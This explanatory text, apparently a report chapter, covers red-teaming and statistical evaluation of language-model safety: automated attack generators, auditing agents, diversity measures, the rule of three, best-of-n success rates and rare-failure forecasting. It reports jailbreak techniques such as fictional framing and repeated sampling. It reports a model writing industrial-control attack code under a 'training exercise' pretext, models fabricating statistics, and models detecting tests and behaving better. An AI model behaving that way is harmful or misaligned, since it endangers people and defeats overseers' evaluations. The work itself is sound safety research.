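The most successful generator was again the least varied, and 83% of its lines contained the same sexual word. The relationship between success and variety isn't perfectly regular, however. Reinforcement learning that started from the sampled questions reduced variety and raised success only slightly. The few-shot questions were already full of the sexual word before further training, so the loss of variety began with the choice of examples and the later training made it worse.

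### People and models together

CheckList already gave users some help from a language model in writing tests. For example, a user types "I really [blank] the flight", and the model suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The user then sorts the suggestions into positive and negative lists and reuses them in other templates.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how useful this help was. They gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six had a list of capabilities to consider, and six had the list, the templates and the language model's suggestions.

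People working unaided found an average of 2.2 serious bugs each, those with the list found 5.5, and those who also had templates and suggestions found 6.2. Most of the improvement came from the list, which was a written reminder of what to look for. People working unaided tested about three capabilities, while those with the list tested seven or eight. The templates and suggestions raised the number of cases in each test from 5 to 198, but the gain in serious bugs is too small to trust with six people in a group.

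The list also helped experts. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment program had tested it extensively, and customers were already using it. In a five-hour session with the list, the team thought of about 30 tests and found many bugs they hadn't known about.

AdaTest (2022) and its successor AdaTest++ (2023) generate tests in rounds. In each round, a language model suggests tests, and a person keeps the ones that reveal a real failure and sorts them into topics. The kept tests then serve as examples for the next round. The person can discard unsuitable suggestions and notice when several odd failures have a common cause. But she also steers the search towards whatever she finds interesting, and she can only read so many suggestions in a day.

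*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also uses a model for most of the person's role. The generator starts from the target's results on an existing benchmark, including the target's written reasoning. It proposes a weakness, writes new questions to test for it, and discards questions that are too easy or too similar to others. It then groups the rest into types of failure, each with a description.

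One kind of failure found in OpenAI's o3-mini was accepting a false statement after it was repeated several times in the prompt. This finding is more useful to a developer than a failure rate because it suggests what to fix. The method can generate tests that differ from those in the benchmark it starts with, but the benchmark still defines the subject, so the method is unlikely to discover a harm that nobody had thought to test for.

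### Auditing agents

Some failures appear only over the course of a conversation, so tests that ask a single question miss them. Perez and colleagues had Gopher play both the user and the chatbot in exchanges of up to 16 turns. When the user side was trying to provoke the chatbot, offensive replies became more common as the exchange went on.

Auditing agents such as Anthropic's Petri are a more capable version of the same idea. Someone has to write the instruction for a Petri auditor, but Bloom, another Anthropic tool from 2025, writes its own scenarios from a description of a behaviour. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), which extends Bloom to users from different cultures, describes Bloom's four stages, each with its own agent.

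Suppose the insurer's tester wants to know whether the chatbot plays down urgent symptoms.

1. The first agent reads her description of the behaviour and works out what it would look like in practice, including the less obvious forms, such as answering politely without mentioning urgency.
2. The second writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. In one, a man has already booked a doctor's appointment for Monday and wants to hear that it is soon enough.
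3. The third plays the man. If the chatbot urges him to go to hospital, he might object that his last visit cost him a day's pay and turned out to be indigestion.
4. The fourth reads the transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present).

An error in the first stage will affect all the later ones. If the agent in that stage interprets "plays down" as only outright reassurance, the scenarios will be designed to elicit reassurance, the judge will look for it, and a chatbot that merely omits the warning will score 1.

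The choice of model for each role also affects the result. When Ayad and colleagues ran the same targets with different models playing the user, the average score was 4.32 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.09 with Gemini 3 Flash. They chose Gemini 3 Flash because it was nearly as good at drawing out the behaviours and much cheaper. Selecting a model for this ability suits a search for failures but not an estimate of their frequency, because members of the public aren't selected for their ability to make a chatbot misbehave.

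Testers can use agents to cover a wide range of behaviour, as an audit of several Claude models did. Anthropic publishes a constitution of about 30,000 words that describes how Claude should behave. The researchers split it into 205 testable statements, or tenets, such as the rule that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. For each tenet, a Petri auditor agent built a scenario and pursued it for up to 30 turns, often with simulated tools. A judge model scored every transcript on 38 scales, and another model reviewed the transcripts that the judge flagged.

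For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge flagged 20 of 205 transcripts and the review confirmed 4 violations. For the older Sonnet 4, the judge flagged 74 of 200 and the review confirmed 30. Confirmed violations were less than half the number of flags in both cases, so it matters whether a reported figure counts flags or confirmed failures.

The long conversations uncovered failures that a list of prompts had not. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in Anthropic's own tests, but in the audit it wrote attack code for industrial control equipment after the auditor presented the work as a training exercise.

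Agents are expensive to run, so the auditors mostly tested each tenet once, and another run might have given a different result. Some models also detect that a scenario is artificial. Petri also missed a very common failure, fabricated claims, which the auditors found with a second tool, SURF. SURF writes single questions and keeps refining the ones that draw violations. Using only the 55 most important tenets, it produced 106 confirmed violations from Sonnet 4.6, and 72% of them were fabricated claims, such as statistics from studies that the user had never supplied. The 106 is not a measure of how often the model violates the tenets, because SURF concentrates on questions that draw violations.

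### The trade-off between success and variety

A generator that gets a reward for each failure has no reason to look for a second kind. Suppose that the insurer's chatbot gives harmful answers to 40% of questions about chest pain, 10% of questions about medicines and 5% of questions about children's fevers. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of tests that a generator spends on each topic, then

expected success = 0.40 × p₁ + 0.10 × p₂ + 0.05 × p₃

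An even split gives a success rate of 18%. The highest possible rate is 40%, which requires asking only about chest pain. Collapsing onto a single topic is therefore the correct solution to the problem the generator was set.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting mix of questions, like the one that Perez and colleagues used. The standard form is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and if β is the strength of the penalty, the best share for each topic is proportional to

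starting share × e^(success rate / β)

If the starting mix is even and β is 0.5, chest pain gets 49% of the questions and overall success is 23%. If β is 0.1, chest pain gets 93% and success rises to 38%. The tester can choose any point between these, but she can't have both the highest success and the original variety. The rise from 23% to 38% doesn't mean that the chatbot has become less safe, since it answers each question the same way in both cases.

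To measure variety, a tester can convert each test into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine distance between two embeddings is near 0 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and larger when they differ. The average distance over all pairs of tests is a simple measure of diversity. Unlike Self-BLEU, it can reflect that "If you were invisible, what would you do?" and "How would you behave if nobody could see you?" are almost the same question.

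Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used this measure to track a generator as it learned, to try to reproduce a loss of variety that Bullwinkel and others had reported. The generator, Qwen2.5-14B, and the target, Phi-4-mini, were open models that trained against each other. The generator earned a reward for each successful attack, and the target learned to refuse the attacks that had worked.

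At 24 points in each run, the generator wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured the average distance between attacks on the same request, compared it with the distance before training, and tried the attacks on an untrained copy of the target.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original diversity left at the final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Requests for which the first attack succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
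| Requests for which the first attack succeeded, at the final check | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Diversity fell unevenly. In run 2 it rose to 1.66 times its original level after the second update, and in run 1 it stayed above its original level for the first eight updates. A tester who checked only early in training would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied. The style of the attacks also changed. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up none of the 20 successes before training and 63% of the 5,616 successes near the end.

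The experiment had only three runs, all using the same 26 requests. Tava decided to stop after seeing that diversity had dropped, partly for budget reasons, and stopping at that point makes the results look firmer than they are. The attacks also became longer in all three runs, and longer texts tend to have closer embeddings. When he compared attacks of similar length, about 70% of the diversity remained instead of just over 60%. He did no comparison run against a fixed target, so the experiment can't separate the loss caused by the reward from the loss caused by training the two models against each other. Still, diversity also fell in the two earlier experiments, which used different models and different measures of variety.

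Some designs make variety part of the goal. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) require a minimum level of diversity and successful attacks in a minimum share of threat categories. They report 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in one open model, against 12 for human experts with the same number of queries, though nobody else appears to have checked these figures. A category counts as covered only if at least one attack in it succeeds, so an uncovered category could mean either that the model is safe there or that the search was inadequate.

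### Recognising a narrow set

A tester usually receives a finished set of tests and has to judge how varied it is. The easiest check is to count near-duplicates. Tava classed two attacks as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.95. By the end of training, 13% to 21% of the attacks were near-duplicates, up from less than 5%.

The near-duplicate count and the average distance can give different impressions, so both are worth checking. In a set of four tests, three might be nearly identical (0.02 apart) and the fourth 0.40 from each of them. The average over the six pairs is then (3 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.40) / 6 = 0.21. Tava's generator had a similar average before training, when it produced almost no near-duplicates, whereas three of these four tests are near-duplicates. The count can also miss repetition that the average would show, because a generator can reword one template just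 enough to stay under the cutoff.

It also helps to sort the tests by topic and see how large the biggest topic is. Perez and colleagues grouped their successful questions into 100 clusters. By reading a few questions from each, they found that the chatbot tended to go along with questionable premises, such as being able to steal anything and get away with it. The tester should group all her tests, not only the successful ones. If 90% of the insurer's tests concern chest pain, she can learn very little about medicines from a low overall failure rate.

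The most informative sign of whether to continue testing is whether new tests still reveal new kinds of failure. A rule due to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good roughly estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, by dividing the number of kinds seen only once by the total number of failures. If a tester has found 60 failures, and 3 kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 3 in 60, or 5%. If 30 kinds had appeared only once, it would be about 50%, and she would have good reason to continue. The rule assumes that she keeps drawing tests in the same way.

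She also has to decide what counts as a new kind of failure. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose, as a practical standard, that a failure is new if the fixes for old ones don't prevent it. They work with agents that use tools such as email and bank transfers. For each failure an existing benchmark exposes, they write a short safety rule and add it to the agent's instructions, until the agent passes the whole benchmark. Then they run new tests on the agent with the rules in place.

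For the insurer, one such rule might be "You must urge immediate care when a member reports chest pain". If the chatbot still tells a member with a numb arm that care can wait, the old tests missed this failure.

Across three benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that more than 20% of their new tests still produced unsafe behaviour after they had added all the rules. This share grew as they generated more tests, so the search had not run out of failures to find. Some of these may be the same underlying failures as before, because a model can follow a rule in the case it was written for and ignore it elsewhere. This is a real possibility for the inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o-mini, used in the main experiments.

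When new kinds of failure stop appearing, either the target has no others or the generator isn't producing tests that would reveal them. More tests from the same generator can't show which is true, but a different generator sometimes can. SURF, for example, found dozens of fabricated claims in a model that had violated only 4 of 205 tenets under Petri.

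## What a failure and a clean result each establish

Suppose the insurer's tester finds that the chatbot told a man with a numb arm to wait until Monday. She resends the same messages with the same settings and gets the same advice. She now knows the chatbot can give this answer, and no number of good answers to other questions will change that. If she had instead sent 200 questions and found nothing wrong, she would know only that harmful answers are probably not very common among questions like hers.

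### What one failure proves

Red teaming can serve as a kind of "existence proof", in the words of Chouldechova and colleagues. One example is enough for this, without a representative sample, provided that the judge's verdict is right and others can reproduce the failure under the stated conditions. Those conditions are part of the finding. If the chatbot gives the bad advice only after the tester edits its system prompt, she has shown a failure in the edited chatbot, but not yet in the one that members use.

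Kaur expresses this as odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The claim here is that some way of asking would get the bad advice from the chatbot. If there is a 1% chance of recording such a failure by mistake, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds of the claim by 1/0.01, or 100. A clean result barely changes the odds, however many questions the tester sends, because a chatbot that gives the bad advice only very rarely would usually pass too.

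A single failure is poor evidence of how often a model fails. If the tester draws 200 questions at random and one reply is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36. If she found the failure by searching for it, she can't calculate an interval, because the number of failures she finds depends on how hard she searches.

### The rule of three

A clean result does give information about frequency. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, the probability that one reply is harmless is 1 − p. The probability that n independent replies are all harmless is therefore

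chance of a clean result = (1 − p)^n

If a model's true harm rate is 1%, the chance that a test of 200 questions finds no harmful output is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If a 1% rate is unacceptable, the insurer's tester has that same chance of wrongly certifying the model.

To get an upper bound on the harm rate, the tester asks how high the rate could be before a clean result became surprising. The usual convention is to call a result surprising if its probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

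upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 200 clean replies, the bound is 1.5%. For 520, the number of harmful requests in the well-known AdvBench list, it is 0.57%, or one in 174. A tester needs about 3,000 clean replies to support the claim that fewer than one reply in a thousand is harmful.

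The 95% upper bound of 0.57% from 520 clean replies means that if the true rate of harmful replies were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would come back clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.57% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

Kaur calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would produce a clean result:

| True harm rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
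|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Suppose a model gives a harmful output in 1 conversation in 100,000. A suite of 2,100 tests will come back clean 97.9% of the time, even though the model will produce about 100 harmful outputs daily if it has ten million conversations a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the conversations, which they often don't.

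### When a clean result is evidence of safety

A company can always calculate the upper bound on the harm rate, but it usually wants to know whether a clean result should make it more confident that its model is safe. Kaur starts with two hypotheses, one that the harm rate is unacceptable, say 1%, and the other that it is acceptable, say 0.5%.

A chatbot with a failure rate of 1% has a 0.54% chance of passing all 520 tests, and one with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 7.4% chance. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 0.073, which is the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the chatbot has the unacceptable 1% rate. If the insurer thought the two rates equally likely before testing, it should now put the probability of the 1% rate at about 7%.

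If the rates are ten times lower, at 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, and the probability that the chatbot has the unacceptable rate falls only from 50% to 44%. A test of the same size provides much less evidence here because both chatbots would probably pass.

In general, if p_u is the unacceptable rate and p_s the acceptable one,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

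The insurer can decide in advance how small this ratio must be and solve for n. With an acceptable rate of half the unacceptable one, the number of clean replies it needs is:

| Unacceptable rate | To halve the odds | To divide the odds by 10 | To divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
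| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a chatbot is unacceptable should fall before release depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unacceptable chatbot would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule is to release only if the evidence divides those odds by at least 100.

Kaur's two theorems follow from the same formula once the company sets a limit on the number of tests it can afford. For any limit N and any required likelihood ratio τ, there is a boundary rate of approximately

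boundary = −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. The first theorem is that above this boundary, a test within the budget can provide the required evidence if it comes back clean. The second is that below the boundary, no such test can. With a limit of 100,000 tests and a requirement only to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur thinks that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

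The boundary is less fixed than Kaur's word "impossibility" for the second theorem might suggest. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and Perez and colleagues sent half a million questions to a chatbot in 2022. If those questions had been independent, the boundary would have been about 1 in 360,000. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers raises the rate of answers scored as failures, which can move that rate above the boundary. Changing r has a smaller effect in one direction, since the company would still need half as many tests as in the table even if the acceptable rate were zero. In the other direction, the number of tests rises without limit as the acceptable rate approaches the unacceptable one.

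Requiring a clean result can also lead a company to reject an acceptable chatbot. In the first example, a chatbot with the acceptable rate of 0.5% had only a 7.4% chance of passing all 520 tests, so a company that required a clean result would reject it more than nine times in ten. A clean result is strong evidence here partly because even acceptable chatbots rarely produce one.

### Comparing a clean result with one failure

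Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean result with the evidence from exactly one failure in the same test. The likelihood ratio for one failure is

(1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

For 520 tests and an acceptable rate of half the unacceptable one, the results multiply the odds of the unacceptable rate as follows:

| Unacceptable rate | Clean result | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
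| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A number close to 1 means weak evidence. At 0.01%, a clean result is almost worthless as evidence, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds that the rate is unacceptable. The two results are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%, and above that the clean result is stronger. Kaur presents this as a correction to critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

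This is correct but easy to misread. If the unacceptable rate is above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 tests is evidence of safety. At an unacceptable rate of 1%, for example, the tester would expect about five failures, so one failure is reassuring, though less so than none. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean result the stronger evidence, only when the unacceptable rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. A single failure still proves that the model can fail. If it is advice to ignore a heart attack, the insurer will want to fix it whatever the failure implies about the rate.

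### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight published suites. If a model's harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 tests to keep the chance of falsely certifying the model below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. If the rate is 0.1%, a suite needs about 3,000 tests, and none of the eight has that many. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 harmful requests, 73% of the time.

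The suites are worse at comparing two models. Kaur simulated tests of a model with a harm rate of 1% and an improved version with a rate of 0.5%, and counted how often the difference was statistically significant. It was significant 15% of the time with the smallest suite, XSTest (250 prompts), 23% with AdvBench, and 59% with the largest, SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). Reaching the conventional standard of 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. So a developer who reports that an update halved the harm rate usually needs a much larger test than one who reports a bound on a single model's rate.

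The audit takes only the size from each suite. Kaur assumed the harm rates, based on published estimates that are sparse for the newest models, and applied the same rates to all eight suites. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The percentages are therefore best read as a guide to what a test of a given size could show at a given harm rate.

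Kaur concludes that skilled attacks can provide evidence more efficiently than large fixed benchmarks. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security company, which may be relevant to readers weighing that conclusion. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and anyone can check it with a calculator. The assumption that the tests are independent is more doubtful.

### Tests from the same template

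A clean result on 520 tests supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate only if the tests are independent. In many suites they are not, because groups of similar prompts, such as sentences from one template, tend to pass or fail together.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction, the design effect. If tests come in families of size m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, then

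design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect. With families of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 tests are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, and the 520 tests are equivalent to about 153. At that correlation, 200 sentences from a single CheckList template would be equivalent to about 10.

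The correction is approximate, particularly for clean results. Putting 274 into the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1%. Kaur recommends calculating the bound with a model that represents the correlation within families directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives about 0.8%. Both bounds are weaker than 0.57%. A tester who doesn't know ρ can estimate it from results that contain some failures, but not from a clean result, which has no failures to show how they cluster.

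Sampling several replies to each prompt creates the same problem. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and in four cases the model gave a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as one test gives a confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful.

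Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, that rate could be from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%). According to the card, about half of the model's responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. Because a single prompt can produce several harmful responses, the 1,640 responses provide less evidence than 1,640 independent tests would.

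### Repeated attempts

Sampling more than once also changes what an attack success rate measures. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of complying each time it receives a certain harmful request. The chance that it complies at least once in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. A tester could correctly report either 1% or 98% for the same model and request.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The researchers who devised the first attack sampled 8 replies under each of 49 settings for how randomly the model chooses words. They picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 replies and counted a success if it was harmful. The rival attack refined a string of characters over 500 steps, added it to the request, and got one reply. The success rates were 89% for the first attack and 31% for the rival, and the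 researchers concluded that their own attack was more effective. The figures don't support this conclusion, because the first attack had 392 chances to succeed and the rival had one.

To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests and 49 replies to each under every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed at around 20%, except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

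These results are compatible because the same average can come from different distributions of risk. If a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the rest, it complies with 20% of them whether each is tried once or 49 times. If it instead complies with each request a fifth of the time, it complies with about 20% when each is tried once, but with almost 100% at least once in 49 tries. Randomness moved Llama 2 some way from the first pattern towards the second.

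Sending the same plain prompt many times can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 prompts that Chu's team had used to compare 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, and many of the prompts were barely harmful. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-50 figure for a new attack should show that it beats sending the unaltered prompts 50 times.

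More recent models show the same effect. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five small open models. When the researchers took only each model's most likely reply, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. The judge's mistakes probably account for some of this. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if the model never complied.

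Which figure to use depends on which user the tester has in mind. The insurer's member asks about her chest once or twice, so the rate for one try describes her risk better. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking unless the product limits the number of requests.

### Positive controls

The tests so far have been lists of prompts. An adaptive search needs a different calculation because its probability of finding a failure isn't the harm rate. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the probability that the search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀, the probability that it finds one in a safe model. If none of n independent searches finds a failure, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

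Suppose a search elicits harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed search multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the unacceptable rate of harmful output is 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. If the search instead succeeds on 90% of both unsafe and safe models, a failed search doesn't change the odds, because it is equally likely either way. If it succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed searches together are slightly weaker evidence than one failed search of the first kind. Kaur chose these numbers to illustrate the point and did not measure them.

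A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a failed search informative. To judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is, the tester needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault she is looking for. The insurer's tester could make one by instructing a copy of the chatbot to "reassure members that their symptoms can wait." If her search finds the fault in this copy 9 times in 10, a clean result on the real chatbot is some evidence that it doesn't have the fault. If the search finds it only once in 10 tries, she should improve the search before drawing any conclusion from a clean result.

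Anthropic's auditing agent found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. If it also found 70% of real faults and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would reduce the odds that a model has a fault to 30% of what they were before the audit. Kaur says that laboratories often build reference models of this kind but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

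A positive control can make the search look more effective than it is. A fault that a researcher planted may be easier to find than one that arose in training, and the model being tested may recognise the test and behave better than usual. q₀ is also harder to measure than q₁, because the tester needs a model that she already knows to be acceptable. If she can only put an upper limit on q₀, she can use that limit to get a cautious estimate of how much evidence her clean result provides.

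### Forecasting rare failures

Engineers can estimate the chance of a bridge collapse before it happens by measuring ordinary strain, which can indicate how close the bridge is to failing. Something similar may be possible with language models, because a reply that the judge passes can still indicate how close the model came to producing a harmful one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea using a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the behaviour in question. A tester who samples one reply learns only whether that reply is harmful. If she estimates the probability, she can distinguish a query with a 1-in-100 chance of a harmful reply from one with a 1-in-a-billion chance, even though both will usually produce a harmless reply.

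The forecast concerns the riskiest queries. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of the insurer's questions has a 1-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. Looking at ten times as many questions has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for the riskiest question in 10,000 and −1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000, or chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60.

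To fit the pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot these against the logarithm of how rare such a score is, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. This method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. They assume the pattern is the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight.

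The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% across all the sample sizes and models in that experiment. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, rather than only the riskiest, did so 72% of the time.

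This is impressive for a forecast of something a hundred times rarer than anything in the sample, but a factor of ten either way is a wide margin. If the forecast is 1%, the true rate could be 0.1% or 10%. Most of the experiments also targeted one exact sentence, because the researchers could compute its probability directly. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled replies repeatedly and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of these cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

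The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that users don't change their questions in response to the answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may well change theirs. They tested forecasts to at most 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. If a model is tested on 1,000 queries and then has ten million conversations a day, forecasting even the first day means extrapolating to 10,000 times as many, and nobody has checked whether the trend stays linear that far.

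In earlier work under much simpler conditions, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used tiny models with one, two or four layers. They tried to estimate how often a model would produce a given word or word fragment next when the input was a random sequence from a known distribution. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these by running about four billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

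The best methods used importance sampling. The tester samples from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. For example, if half of the samples from the new distribution show the event, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original distribution, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which doesn't require an example of the event. This did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. They remained interested in it because importance sampling can't work when nobody can find an example.

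By 2026 researchers had moved from single words to whole replies. Angell and colleagues alter the target model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often. They sample replies from the altered model and weight each one by how likely the original model would have been to write it. With 500 samples they can estimate a harm probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a single request, and they generally need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

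One test measured how much the wording of a request matters. A language model rewrote each of 309 harmful requests 25 times. The rewrites were not designed to be more effective at producing harmful replies. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 rewrites. A clean result on the original wording would have been a poor guide to how the model responds when many people ask the same thing in their own words.

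Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewrites to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. This makes the forecast easier than it would be for new requests, for the same reason that tests from one template are less informative than independent ones.

Other follow-ups in 2026 show that the methods are still unsettled. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested estimators on Wu and Hilton's small models. Some often gave a probability of exactly zero because they never found an input that triggered the event, while others tended to overestimate. Which estimator scored best depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. An insurer worried about missed heart attacks, for example, might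 reasonably prefer one that overestimates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes instead training the model so that its worst case over many tasks is easier to forecast from a few.

Most of these methods require access that an outside tester lacks. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, and Jones and colleagues relied mostly on exact output probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use only prompts and replies. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones, just as a 1-in-1,000 event can be three successive 1-in-10 events. To estimate how often a model writes an extremely long reply, they find the prompts that produce the longest tenth of replies, search for variations that produce replies at least as long, and repeat. They could estimate some probabilities with as few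 as 200 evaluations, and they tried the method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This works because length comes in degrees, so the search can measure its progress. Eshra and colleagues measured only excessive length and repetition, and they generated their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. They say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. For a comparable search, the insurer would need a judge that could score how close a harmless reply came to telling someone with chest pain to wait, and questions that resembled what members type.

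These results don't contradict Kaur's second theorem, which applies only to clean results from independent tests that each come out harmful or harmless. Forecasts can provide evidence about rarer harms by using more information from each test, but they assume that the riskiest queries in deployment continue a pattern measured in the laboratory.

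## How the tester's background limits what is found

The calculations so far apply only to the kinds of question the tester sends. If the insurer's tester writes every question in English, even 3,000 clean replies are no evidence about the replies that members who write in Tagalog will get.

### The argument from perspective

Before testing begins, somebody chooses which harms, languages and settings to test, and the choice depends on what that person knows. The insurer's tester includes chest pain because she has heard of people who waited too long. It may not occur to her that some members use the chatbot on behalf of a parent and translate the parent's description of the pain word for word. If she leaves these members out, she can't discover the omission by sending more questions of the kinds she chose.

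A test for one harm can also turn up another, but only if someone reads the transcript and recognises the problem. For example, a reply to a question about chest pain might insult the member's religion. The judge would not flag the insult, because it scores only whether the reply urges prompt medical help.

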